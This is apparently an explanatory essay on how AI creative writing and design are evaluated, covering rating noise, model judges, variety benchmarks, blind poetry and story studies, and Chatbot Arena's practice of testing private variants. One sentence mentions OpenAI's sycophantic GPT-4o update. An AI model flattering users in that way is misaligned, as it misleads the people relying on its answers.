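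Each story had only about 2.2 human ratings, and noise in these ratings lowers every correlation. Suppose two readers' ratings have a correlation of 0.3. The average of k readers then has a reliability of 0.3k/(1 + 0.3(k − 1)), or about 0.49 for k = 2.2. A formula that perfectly matched the average opinion of a large group would therefore have a correlation of only √0.49, or 0.7, with these ratings. Correcting for this would raise the correlation for grammar from 0.29 to about 0.42, but the Creativity Index's from 0.07 to only 0.10. With more readers, the study might have found a moderate relationship with grammar, but the Creativity Index's correlation would still have been very weak.

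Translation is a more awkward problem because it could have hidden differences in style between the human and AI stories. The readers could choose English or Italian, and 105 of the 115 were native Italian speakers. Gemini 3 Pro had translated the human stories, so anyone who read them in Italian was judging a machine's sentences. The human stories were also chosen at random from an amateur forum, so the study doesn't show how the models compare with good writers.

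### Model judges and Reddit votes

The judge in Lu and colleagues' study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, gave human plots higher scores than AI plots, while Llama 3.3 70B preferred AI stories. Whether a model judge is biased towards machine writing can therefore depend on the judge, the instructions and the texts.

Lu and colleagues also asked Claude about each of 20 solutions three times, and its verdict stayed the same in only 40% of cases. When they changed "conventional" to "unconventional" in the question, about 20% of the verdicts were contradictory. They report that the judge was only 51% accurate at separating human plots from AI ones, partly because the pass mark was so strict that only three of the 300 plots passed, all of them written by people. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, the averages in the earlier table imply that a random human plot would outscore a random AI plot about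 76% of the time. Asking a judge to compare two texts avoids the need for a pass mark.

*LitBench* (Fein, Russo and colleagues, 2025) tested judges this way on 2,480 pairs of human-written stories from Reddit's WritingPrompts forum. Both stories in a pair answered the same prompt, and the judge had to pick the one with more upvotes. Every story had at least 10 upvotes, and Fein and colleagues removed pairs with similar totals. The more popular story was always posted later, so it couldn't have won by being online longer. Longer stories originally won 65% of the time, so Fein and colleagues also removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often.

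Model judges often favour whichever text comes first or last, so Fein and colleagues showed every pair in both orders and averaged the results. The best ready-made judge, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the votes 73% of the time, compared with 70% for GPT-4.1 and 58% for the small Llama 3.1 8B. Guessing would give 50%.

They then trained small models on another 43,827 pairs, and the best reached 78%. One kind of trained judge gives each story a score r and sets the probability that readers prefer story A to story B at 1/(1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))). If A scores 2 points higher than B, readers should prefer A 88% of the time. Training raises the winners' scores and lowers the losers' until these probabilities fit the votes. A judge trained on data that still favoured long stories learned to pick the longer story in most pairs.

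Agreement with Reddit votes is a limited standard, however. A voter may have read only one of the two stories, and people vote for social reasons as well as for quality. Fein and colleagues found that winners often had a twist or a joke, which suits the forum but not every kind of fiction. Reddit's users are also not typical readers. The trained judges were trained on data from the same forum as the test, so their lead over Claude may reflect a closer fit to its users' tastes. Since nobody measured how often an ordinary reader agrees with the votes, we don't know whether 78% is mediocre or close to the maximum.

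A further experiment suggests that these judges are much less useful for AI stories. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o wrote 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, and a trained judge picked the best and worst of each 64. When 46 people compared the two, they chose the judge's best story 57% of the time and its worst 41% of the time, a small gap for the extremes of 64 stories. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better than chance. Its training data runs to October 2024 and the Reddit stories date from 2023 onwards, so it may have done well on the Reddit pairs partly because it had been trained on them. Alternatively, the AI stories may have been too similar for anyone to rank reliably.

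Leaderboards that use model judges to score writing have these weaknesses too, and their prompts can add others. Some have only a few dozen prompts and sample each one several times, which gives much less information than the same number of stories from different prompts. Others require every story to include elements such as a particular object, character and setting. This makes it easy to produce many different prompts and harder for a model to reuse a stock story, but it also rewards following instructions, and a story that includes all ten required elements may be worse than one that ignores half of them. Tan and colleagues' writing task similarly requires the model to connect a given first sentence to a given last one.

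### Variety across outputs

Every score so far rates one output at a time, and one excellent riddle doesn't show whether the model knows any others.

*NoveltyBench* (Zhang, Diddee and colleagues, 2025) measures variety by drawing ten samples for each of 1,100 prompts, such as "Tell me a riddle". A trained classifier puts two samples in the same group if a user who had seen one would gain nothing from the other. For example, a story with the same plot and new names counts as a repeat. The variety score is the number of groups, from 1 to 10.

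A second score, utility, includes quality. It assumes that after each output the user has an 80% chance of asking for another, and it gives no credit for repeats. If u_i is the quality of output i from 1 to 10, or zero if it repeats an earlier one, the utility of ten outputs is

(1 − 0.8)/(1 − 0.8¹⁰) × (u₁ + 0.8u₂ + 0.8²u₃ + … + 0.8⁹u₁₀)

A model that gives the same perfect answer ten times scores 2.2. Ten different answers of quality 5 score 5.

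| Model | Different outputs in ten | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.76 | 2.36 |
| GPT-4o | 2.88 | 3.27 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.49 | 2.87 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 6.74 | 2.81 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 3.03 | 3.77 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 5.66 | 4.63 |

The leading models of 2024 gave fewer than three distinct outputs out of ten, and smaller models were often more varied. Llama 3.2 1B had the most variety, but its low utility suggests that many of its outputs were poor. Eight of the researchers answered 100 of the prompts, and their answers varied more than most models' answers. The classifier agreed with people on only 79% of test pairs, so small differences between models mean little. Models repeated themselves less when they could see their earlier answers and were told to give a different one.

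Different models can also converge on the same idea. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), by Liwei Jiang and colleagues, reported that when 25 models each wrote 50 metaphors about time, their answers formed two main clusters, "time is a river" and "time is a weaver". The paper measured convergence by the cosine similarity of the answers' embeddings and treated answers with a similarity above 0.8 as very similar.

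Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the experiment with 15 newer models and found one dominant idea instead of two. A river appeared in 80.5% of the answers. The next most common comparisons were a sculptor (18.4%) and a pickpocket (16.4%), and a weaver was only fourth, at 13.6%. In 2,150 answers that the original authors shared, rivers accounted for 90.2% and weaving for 3.3%. Answers about time were also among the least varied of the twelve topics they tried, so the best-known example overstates how repetitive models are in general.

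Schaeffer and colleagues also criticised the similarity threshold of 0.8. The original paper compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts, which had a typical similarity of only 0.11. But two answers to the same prompt share a subject and a format even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 20% to 32% of such pairs with different ideas exceeded the threshold. Pairs in the original study exceeded it two to three times as often, so some convergence remains. Neither study collected metaphors from people, so it is unknown how this compares with human convergence. Many people would presumably also think of a river.

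Tan and colleagues group ten samples by meaning and calculate their semantic entropy, which avoids the need for a similarity threshold. If P₁, P₂ and so on are the groups' shares of the total probability, the entropy is −(P₁ ln P₁ + P₂ ln P₂ + …). It is zero if all the samples express the same idea and 2.3 if ten equally likely samples express ten different ones. Three annotators compared the range of ideas from three models on 50 practical problems. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement with the annotators and 1 is perfect agreement, semantic entropy scored 0.56, cosine similarity scored 0.49, and measures based on shared or repeated words scored at most 0.37.

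Researchers originally developed semantic entropy to detect hallucinations. When a question has one right answer, replies that vary widely in meaning suggest that the model is guessing. For an open-ended task, the same variation may be a range of good ideas or nonsense. Tan and colleagues therefore use model judges to check separately whether the final solution works.

### Originality checked by proof

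In mathematics, a computer can check whether a new idea works. In *ALPS*, Xie, Ye and Zhang (2026) built a test from equations about an unspecified operation ∘ that combines two elements into one. A familiar equation of this kind is x ∘ y = y ∘ x, which means that order doesn't matter. For each equation in the test, the solver must either describe a structure with at least two elements that obeys it, or prove that the equation forces all elements to be equal. Xie and colleagues chose equations for which any such structure must be infinite, so a computer can't find one by trying small cases.

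A program generates new equations without limit, so a model can't have memorised the answers. Standard theorem-proving software solved only 2.2% of the 4,141 main problems, and another 0.6% when given twenty times as long, so known routines rarely work. A solver describes a structure with a list of equations for ∘. Software checks that the list implies the original equation and still allows two different elements. These checks replace a judge's opinion about whether the solution is effective. The solution's originality is inferred from the lack of a memorised answer or routine method.

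OpenAI's o3 solved 9 of 63 easy problems that required a proof, with some intermediate results supplied as hints. A second run reproduced only one of the nine. GPT-4.1 and o4-mini solved none. On 25 hard problems, no model produced a valid structure or a proof. For 23 of them, o3's final list of equations was so strict that it forced all elements to be equal.

The failure on the 25 hard problems is weak evidence that o3 can't invent structures, because nobody knows how many of those problems have one. Of the 114 additional main problems that the theorem provers solved, 110 needed a proof and only four had a structure. If the hard problems have the same mix, about one of the 25 has a structure. The three models are also far behind current ones. Xie and colleagues note that in 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model settled the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a geometry problem that had been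 open for about eighty years.

ALPS also leaves out most of what people ask of a creative model. The problem is fully specified, so the solver never has to decide what is worth making. A valid structure may also interest nobody. Similarly, a limerick can follow every formal rule without being funny, and only its readers can judge whether it is.

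## Blind judgement of creative work by people

In a blind test, judges see a poem, story or picture without knowing who or what made it. Researchers usually give them one of two tasks. In a detection test, the judges guess whether a person or a model made the work. In a preference test, they rate it or choose between two works. A model can do well on one of these tests and badly on the other.

### Picked poems and random poems

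Köbis and Mossink (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence versus Maya Angelou*, ran detection and preference tests on poems by GPT-2, the model that OpenAI had launched with hand-picked samples. Their two experiments had 830 participants. In the second, GPT-2 received the first two lines of poems by professionals such as Maya Angelou and Hermann Hesse, and wrote several continuations of each. Some judges saw the continuation that Köbis and Mossink agreed was best, while others saw one drawn at random from the same batch. Each judge read ten pairs, with GPT-2's poem next to the original. The 185 judges in the detection test could earn €0.50 for a correct answer, and another 384 people said which poem they preferred.

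| | Random GPT-2 poems | Picked GPT-2 poems |
|---|---|---|
| Judges correctly identified the human poem | 65.5% | 53.7% |
| Judges preferred the human poem | 66.9% | 62.3% |

Köbis and Mossink showed both groups of judges the same human poems, alongside GPT-2 poems generated from the same opening lines. One group saw hand-picked GPT-2 poems and the other saw randomly chosen ones. Nothing else differed, so selection must account for the 12-point drop in detection when the poems were hand-picked. A developer's demonstration resembles the hand-picked poems, while someone who uses a model's first output gets something more like the random ones.

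Judges who saw the picked poems did not do significantly better than chance at telling the poems apart, but they may have had a slight ability to do so, since an approximate 95% interval for their accuracy runs from 50% to 58%. Selection made less difference to preference than to detection. Even the best of GPT-2's poems lost more than six comparisons in ten, and telling judges which poem was GPT-2's did not change their preferences.

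### ChatGPT against ten famous poets

In 2024, Brian Porter and Edouard Machery asked ChatGPT 3.5 for short poems in the style of ten poets, from Geoffrey Chaucer to Dorothea Lasky, and used the first five it wrote for each instead of selecting the best. 1,634 people each read five of these imitations and five real poems by the same poet, and guessed whether a person or an AI had written each one. They were right only 46.6% of the time, because they judged ChatGPT's poems to be human more often than they did the real ones. With 16,340 guesses, a score this far below 50% is very unlikely to be chance. It also suggests that the participants noticed a difference but misread it, since reversing every answer would have made them right 53.4% of the time.

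Another 696 people rated ten of the poems, five by ChatGPT and five by people, on 14 qualities. On a scale from 1 to 7, ChatGPT's poems scored about one point higher than people's for overall quality. They also scored higher on every other quality except originality, where the difference could be due to chance. Labels also affected the ratings, which were 0.8 points lower when participants believed that ChatGPT wrote all the poems than when they believed that people wrote them all.

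Each of ChatGPT's five poems scored higher for overall quality than any of the five human poems. Ten poems are a small sample, however many people rate them, but if authorship made no difference, the chance of ChatGPT's poems taking the top five places would be only 1 in 252. The result therefore probably does not depend on a lucky choice of poems from this collection.

Ernest Davis, who had criticised GPT-3 with Gary Marcus, accepted the results but objected to the paper's title, which called AI poetry "indistinguishable" from human poetry. Davis (2024), in *ChatGPT's Poetry is Incompetent and Banal*, shows that a crude rule can distinguish the two. The rule attributes a poem to ChatGPT if it is a Shakespearean sonnet, a single couplet, or a series of four-line stanzas rhyming AABB or ABAB. It correctly classifies about 88% of ChatGPT's poems and 88% of the human ones. Davis wrote the rule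 after reading these poems, so these figures overstate how well it would do on new ones. It also correctly classified 85% of the 702 poems in an anthology, but he did not test it on new poems by ChatGPT.

Davis thinks the participants had a false idea of what AI poetry was like, and would have scored very well if they had seen a few labelled examples first. They also had little experience of poetry, since 90.4% read it a few times a year or less. Porter and Machery suggest, and Davis agrees, that such readers liked ChatGPT's poems because they were easier to understand, and then assumed that the poems they liked were written by people.

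The two sides differ more over what the ratings show about poetic ability. Davis found hardly a single original thought or phrase in ChatGPT's fifty poems. That is the opinion of one reader who knew ChatGPT had produced them, but some of his other points don't depend on taste. One of the "AI" poems is the opening of *The Canterbury Tales* with a few lines missing, and another begins with a whole stanza by Emily Dickinson. Nearly all the rest have the same regular metre, whichever poet ChatGPT was supposed to imitate. Participants in the detection test saw only five of the imitations and could hardly have noticed how alike all fifty were. The ratings are good evidence that ChatGPT could write short poems that occasional readers enjoyed, but poor evidence that it could write like Walt Whitman or that a frequent reader of poetry would want a book of its poems.

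### Sixty models and sixty people

*Evaluating Creative Short Story Generation in Humans and Large Language Models* (Ismayilzada, Stevenson and van der Plas) compared two kinds of judge. Sixty people and 60 models, most of the models from 2024, wrote stories of up to five sentences that included three given words, such as "stamp", "letter" and "send". The instructions were to avoid the obvious plot. Judges rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5 and guessed who had written them.

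| Judges | Creativity of human stories | Creativity of AI stories | Correct guesses about authorship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts | 3.58 | 2.33 | 94% |
| 96 lay readers | 2.45 | 3.65 | 81% |

The experts preferred the human stories by 1.25 points, and the lay readers preferred the AI stories by about as much. Model judges also preferred the AI stories. Ismayilzada and colleagues looked for features of the stories that predicted the ratings. The experts gave higher ratings to stories that differed in meaning from others based on the same three words. The lay readers gave higher ratings to stories with more distinct words, and the models' stories were longer. The models' stories were also more repetitive. The phrase "in the heart of the" appeared 33 times in them, while no five-word phrase appeared more than twice in the human stories.

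Ismayilzada and colleagues attribute the disagreement to expertise, but their experts were two psychology graduate students with some experience of creative writing, not professional authors or editors. The experts also each rated all 431 stories, while the lay readers rated an average of about 14. Someone who has just read fifty stories about magical letters may find the next one tedious, even if it would charm a reader who had seen only 13 other stories on various subjects. To separate the effects of expertise and exposure, the researchers would have had to give some lay readers the full set, or some experts only 14 stories.

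A test is hardly blind if the judges can identify the author 94% of the time. The experts may have disliked the models' stories because the stories were repetitive, or partly because the experts recognised them as AI work. Bias against AI cannot explain the lay readers' ratings, since they usually recognised the AI stories too and still rated them higher.

### Imitating fifty authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) used the judges with the most literary training, 28 writers from leading American graduate programmes in creative writing. These writers and three models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) first wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors. The writers and models received the same instructions, which included 20 excerpts from the author's work and an outline of the passage.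 The writers then served as expert judges of pairs of human and AI passages, never including their own, and 516 college-educated general readers also judged pairs.

For 30 of the imitated authors, Chakrabarty and colleagues also fine-tuned a separate version of GPT-4o, training it further on that author's complete works, excluding the passages that the writers were imitating. The table gives the percentage of votes for the AI passage, calculated from the published odds ratios.

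| Judges and question | Models with instructions only | GPT-4o trained on the author's books |
|---|---|---|
| Experts: which is closer to the author's style? | 29% | 74% |
| Experts: which is better written? | 27% | 58% |
| General readers: which is closer to the author's style? | 51% | 80% |
| General readers: which is better written? | 57% | 70% |

The odds ratios look much more dramatic than the underlying vote shares. Chakrabarty and colleagues divided the odds of choosing the AI passage by the odds of choosing the human passage. Each of these is the inverse of the other, so the result is the square of the ordinary odds, (p/(1 − p))², where p is the probability that judges choose the AI passage. The experts' verdict on style after training has an odds ratio of 8.16, which means that p is 74%, or nearly three votes for the AI passage to every vote for the human one, rather than eight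 to one.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026), a second paper on the experiment, reports that the experts preferred the human passage in 82.7% of cases before the extra training, while the odds ratio implies about 73% of votes. The higher figure probably counts each pair once, by the majority vote of its three experts, since 124 of the 150 pairs is 82.7%. Counting by majority makes the experts look more united than they were.

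Training on the authors' books reversed the experts' preference in both style and quality. The comparison is not exact, because the two columns cover different sets of authors and only GPT-4o had the extra training. But the paper also compares results for each of the 30 authors. With all readers combined, training raised the AI passages' share of votes for style for 29 authors and for quality for 24, so the choice of authors can't explain the change.

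The experts may have changed their minds because training removed faults they disliked, such as clichés, which were more common in the first AI passages. Training may also have removed the signs by which they recognised AI writing. Pangram, a program that detects AI text, identified 97% of the first passages but only 3% of those from the specially trained models. Before this training, the experts were less likely to choose passages that Pangram rated as more likely to be AI writing, and this tendency was much weaker among general readers. This pattern fits either explanation.

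The judges had to explain their choices. According to Chakrabarty and Dhillon, lay judges mostly mentioned flow, clarity and whether a passage was easy to follow. Experts wrote about the narrator's voice, the characters' inner lives and particular images or sentences. Unlike the two graduate students in the short-story study, these experts agreed with general readers once the AI writing was good enough, although by a smaller margin. Experts therefore don't always judge models less favourably.

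The experiment covered only short imitations with a detailed outline, a task that may suit a model better than a writer who has spent years developing a personal style. It did not test whether the same models could write a good novel or choose a subject worth writing about.

### The human work that models compete with

Köbis and Mossink's results show how much a model's success can depend on its opponents. In their first experiment, a smaller version of GPT-2 competed with amateurs who had spent about 11 minutes on the whole task, and readers preferred the human poem 57% of the time. In the second, a larger GPT-2 did worse because it competed with professional poets. Readers preferred the human poem 62% of the time, even when Köbis and Mossink had picked GPT-2's best poems. Davis similarly argues that most of the poets in the ChatGPT study are difficult, and that readers might have judged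 Robert Frost or Dorothy Parker more favourably.

Even within a single study, the result can depend on which human work the AI is compared with. In *Data Journalist Agent* (2026), 53 reviewers compared articles that an AI system had made from data with published human work. On a five-point scale, the AI articles scored 1.02 points higher than those from *The Economist* and 1.20 higher than those from TidyTuesday, a weekly data exercise. They statistically tied with articles from *The Pudding*, which is known for elaborate visual essays. Overall, 39 of the 53 reviewers preferred the AI version, but that number would probably have been lower if all the human articles had come from *The Pudding*.

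In March 2026, *The New York Times* published a quiz that asked readers to choose between human and AI passages. Chakrabarty and colleagues report that more than 86,000 people took part and that 54% preferred the AI writing. A blog post, *AI or Humans?* (2026), mentions that the quiz had only five pairs of passages and that Claude chose the human ones before writing its own versions. The blogger thought that some of the human passages were not especially good and that many poetry readers would recognise one of them. The large number of readers makes the ordinary margin of error tiny, but it does not fix these problems. FlowingData (2026) objected that the passages were too short to need sustained coherence, and expected longer ones to favour human writers.

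A Villanova University study had 1,682 participants and used three human stories and three that an AI generated from them, according to 新京报's *国外一项研究显示，AI生成小说的沉浸感更受欢迎* (2026), a report in a Beijing newspaper. Darth Sahara's *ChatGPT обошёл людей в эксперименте на качество рассказов* (2026) reports that participants rated ChatGPT's versions as better and more engaging, especially when they believed that a person had written them. Because the AI worked from finished stories, the comparison tests its ability to rewrite more than its ability to invent. Three pairs are also far too few to represent fiction in general, as the statistics of repeated samples from five prompts would suggest.

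Longer texts can produce a different result. In *AI translation of literary texts is "fine"* (2026), keen readers compared human and AI translations of book excerpts about 8,000 words long. They preferred the human translations, which some described as more natural or immersive, but could not reliably identify the AI ones. These readers could evidently respond to a difference in quality without knowing its cause, so people's inability to detect AI work is not evidence that it is equally good.

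Even when the judges in a blind test can't tell texts apart, other readers may be able to. In *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon read stories and articles by many different models. For texts by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google models, both named the right company 98% of the time. A claim that texts are "indistinguishable" is therefore incomplete without details of who tried to tell them apart and how much practice they had.

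### What the judges have to decide

The wording of a question can change a result as much as the choice of what the AI is compared with. Before the extra training, general readers in Chakrabarty and colleagues' experiment favoured the AI passages on quality but had no clear preference on style, a distinction that would be lost in a headline saying readers "prefer AI writing". The tasks also differed in what readers saw, since only the style question came with the original author's passage.

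In *LLMs Generate Kitsch* (2026), people chose one of four definitions of kitsch, then compared ten pairs of human and GPT-4o stories and decided which story in each pair was kitschier. Overall, 59.5% of the ratings judged the AI story kitschier. The figure was 85.1% among people who defined kitsch as emotionally charged content and 70.6% among those who defined it as easy pleasure. Because people chose their own definitions, part of the difference may come from differences between the readers who chose each one. Assigning the definitions at random would have isolated their effect.

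Researchers who use several criteria have to decide which to include. The AI articles in *Data Journalist Agent* led by an average of 0.83 points across five criteria. Their lead on one of these, transparency, was 1.49 points, because the system records the source of the information in each sentence. Without that criterion, the average lead would be about 0.67 points. Transparency is a reasonable criterion for journalism, but it contributes a lot to a lead that readers might otherwise attribute to better writing.

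Readers may agree very little even when asked only which of two stories they prefer. In *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026), readers preferred stories by GPT-5 to stories by the older GPT-4o in 60.0% of votes at one reasoning setting and 62.9% at another. Across the study, two readers of the same pair agreed only 53.8% of the time. If every reader had a 60% chance of preferring the newer model's story, whichever pair they were reading, two readers would agree about as often, with probability 0.6² + 0.4², or 52%. The modest average preference can therefore be real even though readers hardly agree about any particular pair.

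A model judge in the same study chose the reasoning model's story in 59 of 60 pairs, whereas readers favored it by only a slight majority overall and leaned the other way for the DeepSeek models. None of these reader studies tested the strongest models of late 2026, so their percentages are more useful as a guide to methods than as a measure of what current models can do.

### When professionals disagree

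Hopkins, Nulty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Human Creativity Benchmark* that most researchers lose information by averaging their judges' ratings and treating disagreement as error. Every competent designer should object to an illegible headline, and a model should learn to avoid that mistake. But when half the designers want a bold image and half want a quiet one, neither group is wrong, and a model should be able to produce either kind instead of a compromise.

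One benchmark has about 15,000 judgements from 28 professionals: 5,940 choices between two outputs, 5,940 ratings and 3,675 written comments. About five professionals judged work in each of five fields (web landing pages, desktop apps, advertising images, brand images and product videos). Four models produced work for each prompt, and the professionals compared every pair of outputs without knowing which models had made them. They then rated each output for how well it followed the prompt, how usable it was and how good it looked. The prompts followed three stages of a design project, from first ideas to a mock-up and then final changes.

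Hopkins and colleagues found that professionals agreed about faults such as unreadable text and a broken layout. When the work was technically sound, they more often explained their choices by taste. One advertising image received visual appeal ratings from 1 to 4. One judge compared it to luxury fashion photography, while another thought it looked cheap. An average rating of about 2.5 would not reflect either judge's opinion.

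Hopkins and colleagues measure agreement between judges with Kendall's W, which is 0 if their rankings have nothing in common and 1 if they are identical. For advertising images, W rose from 0.345 for first ideas to 0.549 for final changes, as comments turned to checkable matters such as typography. For landing pages, it fell from 0.484 to 0.333. With five judges, random rankings would give an average W of 0.2, so some of these values are not far above chance. Hopkins and colleagues also report that judges agreed more about following the prompt than about visual appeal, which is their central prediction. But their tables break agreement down by model and stage, not by type of rating, so readers can't see how large this difference was.

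Another measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. The paper gives 60 values, one for each model at each stage in each field. Just over half are below 0.15, and 12 are negative. Judges with similar tastes can still produce low values, because alpha compares disagreement about the same output with the overall spread of ratings. If one model's outputs are all about equally good, even small random errors in the ratings will bring alpha close to zero.

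Low agreement between judges can come from differences in taste or from noise, and having each judge repeat the comparison can help tell them apart. Suppose half of a group of designers choose poster A over poster B 90% of the time, and the other half choose it 10% of the time. In a second group, everyone chooses at random. In both groups, A gets half of the votes and two different designers agree half of the time. But if each designer judges the posters again, those in the first group will repeat their choice 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), compared with 50% in the second.

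More generally, if each designer has a probability p of choosing A, the rate at which designers agree with their own earlier choices exceeds the rate at which they agree with one another by twice the variance of p across designers. If this gap is zero, the disagreement is noise, and averaging loses no information about individual taste. A large gap means that designers have stable differences, which an average would hide. Hopkins and colleagues did not have designers judge the same pairs more than once, so they can't calculate the gap. The written comments suggest that at least some of the disagreement was taste, but people can give a sensible reason for a choice they would not make again.

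The number of people matters more here than the number of judgements. Five designers can show that tastes differ, but not how common each taste is among designers. The 28 professionals also came from Contra, a network for freelance creative workers whose staff wrote the paper. Contra benefits if clients believe that professional taste is hard to replace. The paper's public files contain about 7,500 judgements, roughly half of the total, which limits what outsiders can check.

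Averages are appropriate for some claims. A company that can use only one poster, for example, needs to know how many people will like it. Hopkins and colleagues themselves combine the choices into rankings of the models. They report that no model led at all three stages in any field and take this as evidence that a single overall score is inadequate. But in six of the 15 combinations of field and stage, the differences between the four models' ratings were not statistically significant, so some changes of leader could be due to chance.

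For brand images, the leading model also depends on the measure. Google's Gemini 3 image model ranked first most often at all three stages. At the stage of first ideas, it took first place in 38% of rankings, against 33% for GPT Image 1.5. But GPT Image won 63% of its paired comparisons at that stage, against 49% for Gemini, so Gemini must often have ranked near the bottom when it did not come first. Uneven performance across prompts is a likelier explanation than differences in taste, because the judges agreed unusually closely about Gemini's images (an alpha of 0.59).

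## Preference leaderboards and accuracy audits of systems in use

A public website can collect millions of votes on prompts that its visitors write, whereas five designers can judge a few hundred images. The best-known site of this kind is Chatbot Arena, which started at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. A visitor types a prompt, two anonymous models answer it, and the visitor votes for one answer or declares a tie. Willison (2025) wrote in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena* that billions of dollars of investment depended on the resulting scores.

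The votes show which answers people like. To find out how often answers are true, researchers and journalists audit finished products by sending ordinary questions to a chatbot and checking its answers.

### From votes to ratings

A model's share of votes depends partly on which opponents it happened to meet. The arena therefore uses the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for estimating skill from paired comparisons. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that a voter prefers A is

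1/(1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. If A is rated 1300 and B is rated 1200, A should win 1/(1 + 10^(−100/400)), or 64%, of its contests with B, counting a tie as half a win.

| Rating gap | Expected win rate of the higher-rated model |
|---|---|
| 10 | 51% |
| 50 | 57% |
| 100 | 64% |
| 200 | 76% |
| 400 | 91% |

A gap of 10 points can separate several places on a crowded leaderboard, but a user who switched to the higher-rated model would hardly notice the difference. Confirming that a lead this small exists would take about 4,600 votes between the two models.

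A preference leaderboard can compare two models that voters have never judged side by side. If A leads B by 100 points and B leads C by 100, the rating formula predicts that A will beat C 76% of the time. The prediction fails if voters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. The method also needs a representative sample of each model's contests, a requirement that became the main point of dispute in 2025.

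### What a vote measures

A vote records which of two answers a visitor preferred, for whatever reason. A visitor who asks for a limerick can judge it by reading it, but one who asks when a bridge opened usually doesn't know the date and may not look it up before voting.

Suppose model A always gives the right date and model B always gives a wrong one in livelier prose. If 20% of voters check the date and vote for A, and 60% of the others vote for B because they prefer its style, A gets 20% + 0.8 × 40%, or 52% of the votes, a lead of only about 14 points on the Elo scale. These percentages are invented, but they show why an arena rating is poor evidence of factual accuracy. OpenAI's A/B tests of the sycophantic GPT-4o update had a similar weakness.

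Length and formatting also sway voters. In August 2024 the arena's operators introduced an adjustment called style control, which adds terms to the rating formula for differences between the two answers in length and in the number of headings, lists and bold passages. Length had by far the largest effect. After the adjustment, some small models that wrote long, heavily formatted answers dropped in the ranking. But the adjustment treats padding and useful detail alike, because both make an answer longer, so it probably takes away some credit that thorough answers deserved.

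The visitors also choose the subjects. *Peeking Behind Closed Doors* (2025), a paper on the risks of private evaluation, warns that models may become fitted to the formats and topics popular on the site. A high rating is then weaker evidence of how well a model handles requests that visitors seldom make.

### The best of many variants

Developers could enter unreleased models in the arena under code names. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, examined data on 2 million contests, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. In the first three months of 2025 they counted 27 private variants from Meta (which was about to release Llama 4), 10 from Google, one from the startup Reka and none from academic laboratories. Because the arena published scores only for models that became public, a developer could test many variants, release the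 one with the highest score and never mention the others.

Selecting the best of several models inflates its score, just as selecting the best of several outputs does. Suppose a developer submits ten equally good variants. Their measured scores will still differ by chance, and the highest of ten draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The top variant therefore looks about 1.5 standard errors better than it is. The size of this overestimate in rating points depends on how many votes each variant received. For contests between evenly matched models without ties, the standard error is about 11 points after 1,000 votes and 6 points after 3,000.

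| Equally good variants tested | Average overstatement, in standard errors | After 1,000 votes each | After 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points | 4 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 points | 10 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 points | 13 points |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 points | 14 points |

Singh and colleagues used a simulation to estimate much larger gains, but their paper gives conflicting figures of about 100 points for ten variants and about 50 points for twenty. The site's operators, now called Arena, replied that the simulated gain depended on a spread of scores that the researchers had chosen arbitrarily. Arena estimated a gain of about 11 points for 50 variants with 3,000 votes, close to the 14 points in the table.

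The simulated variants also differed in real skill. If the true ratings of ten variants have a standard deviation of 11 points, and each measured rating, based on 1,000 votes, has a standard error of 11, the winner will score about 24 points above the average variant. Half of that lead is luck and will vanish with new votes. The other half reflects real skill, though only as judged by people who vote on the site. Arena has a fair point that a good test should help developers find their best model, but a rival that enters a single model cannot pick the best of several.

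Singh and colleagues also ran an experiment on the live site. They submitted two identical copies of Aya-Vision-8B, a model made by Cohere, where several of them worked. One copy scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena objected that the margins of error, about 20 points either way, overlapped. They did, and the difference of about 1.1 standard errors is within ordinary noise. But a developer could exploit that noise by publishing the 1069 and withdrawing the 1052, gaining four places without improving the model.

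In a second trial, two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models ranked between them. The 38-point gap is a little over two standard errors, so it probably reflects a real difference in what voters liked.

How long the overstatement lasts depends on how the site handles the votes used to select the model. If a published score combines 2,000 votes from private testing with 2,000 later ones, about half of the original overstatement remains. Arena had been announcing scores once a model had 2,000 votes, including votes from testing. It now planned to mark a score as provisional until the model had another 2,000 votes after release, but only if the developer had tested more than ten models in parallel. The rule would not cover a developer that tested exactly ten, and its top-scoring model would be overrated by about 12 points if each model had received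 2,000 votes.

Singh and colleagues proposed that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each developer to a few variants at a time, such as three. Arena did not go that far, but it promised to state openly that any developer may test several variants and to mark retired models clearly. The two sides also disagreed about whether the old practice had been secret. Arena said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024 and that it had helped Cohere test nine such models in 2025. Singh and colleagues did not address these claims in their paper, but they had written there that only some developers seemed to know they could enter many variants at once.

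### Who gets the votes and the prompts

Private variants also bring in data, because a developer that serves its own model sees every prompt the arena sends to it and can train on those prompts. When Cohere went from one variant to three, its share of the arena's prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of all the arena's data and OpenAI 20.4%. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in up to 34% of contests on its busiest day, while Reka's maximum was 3.3%. Arena explained that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

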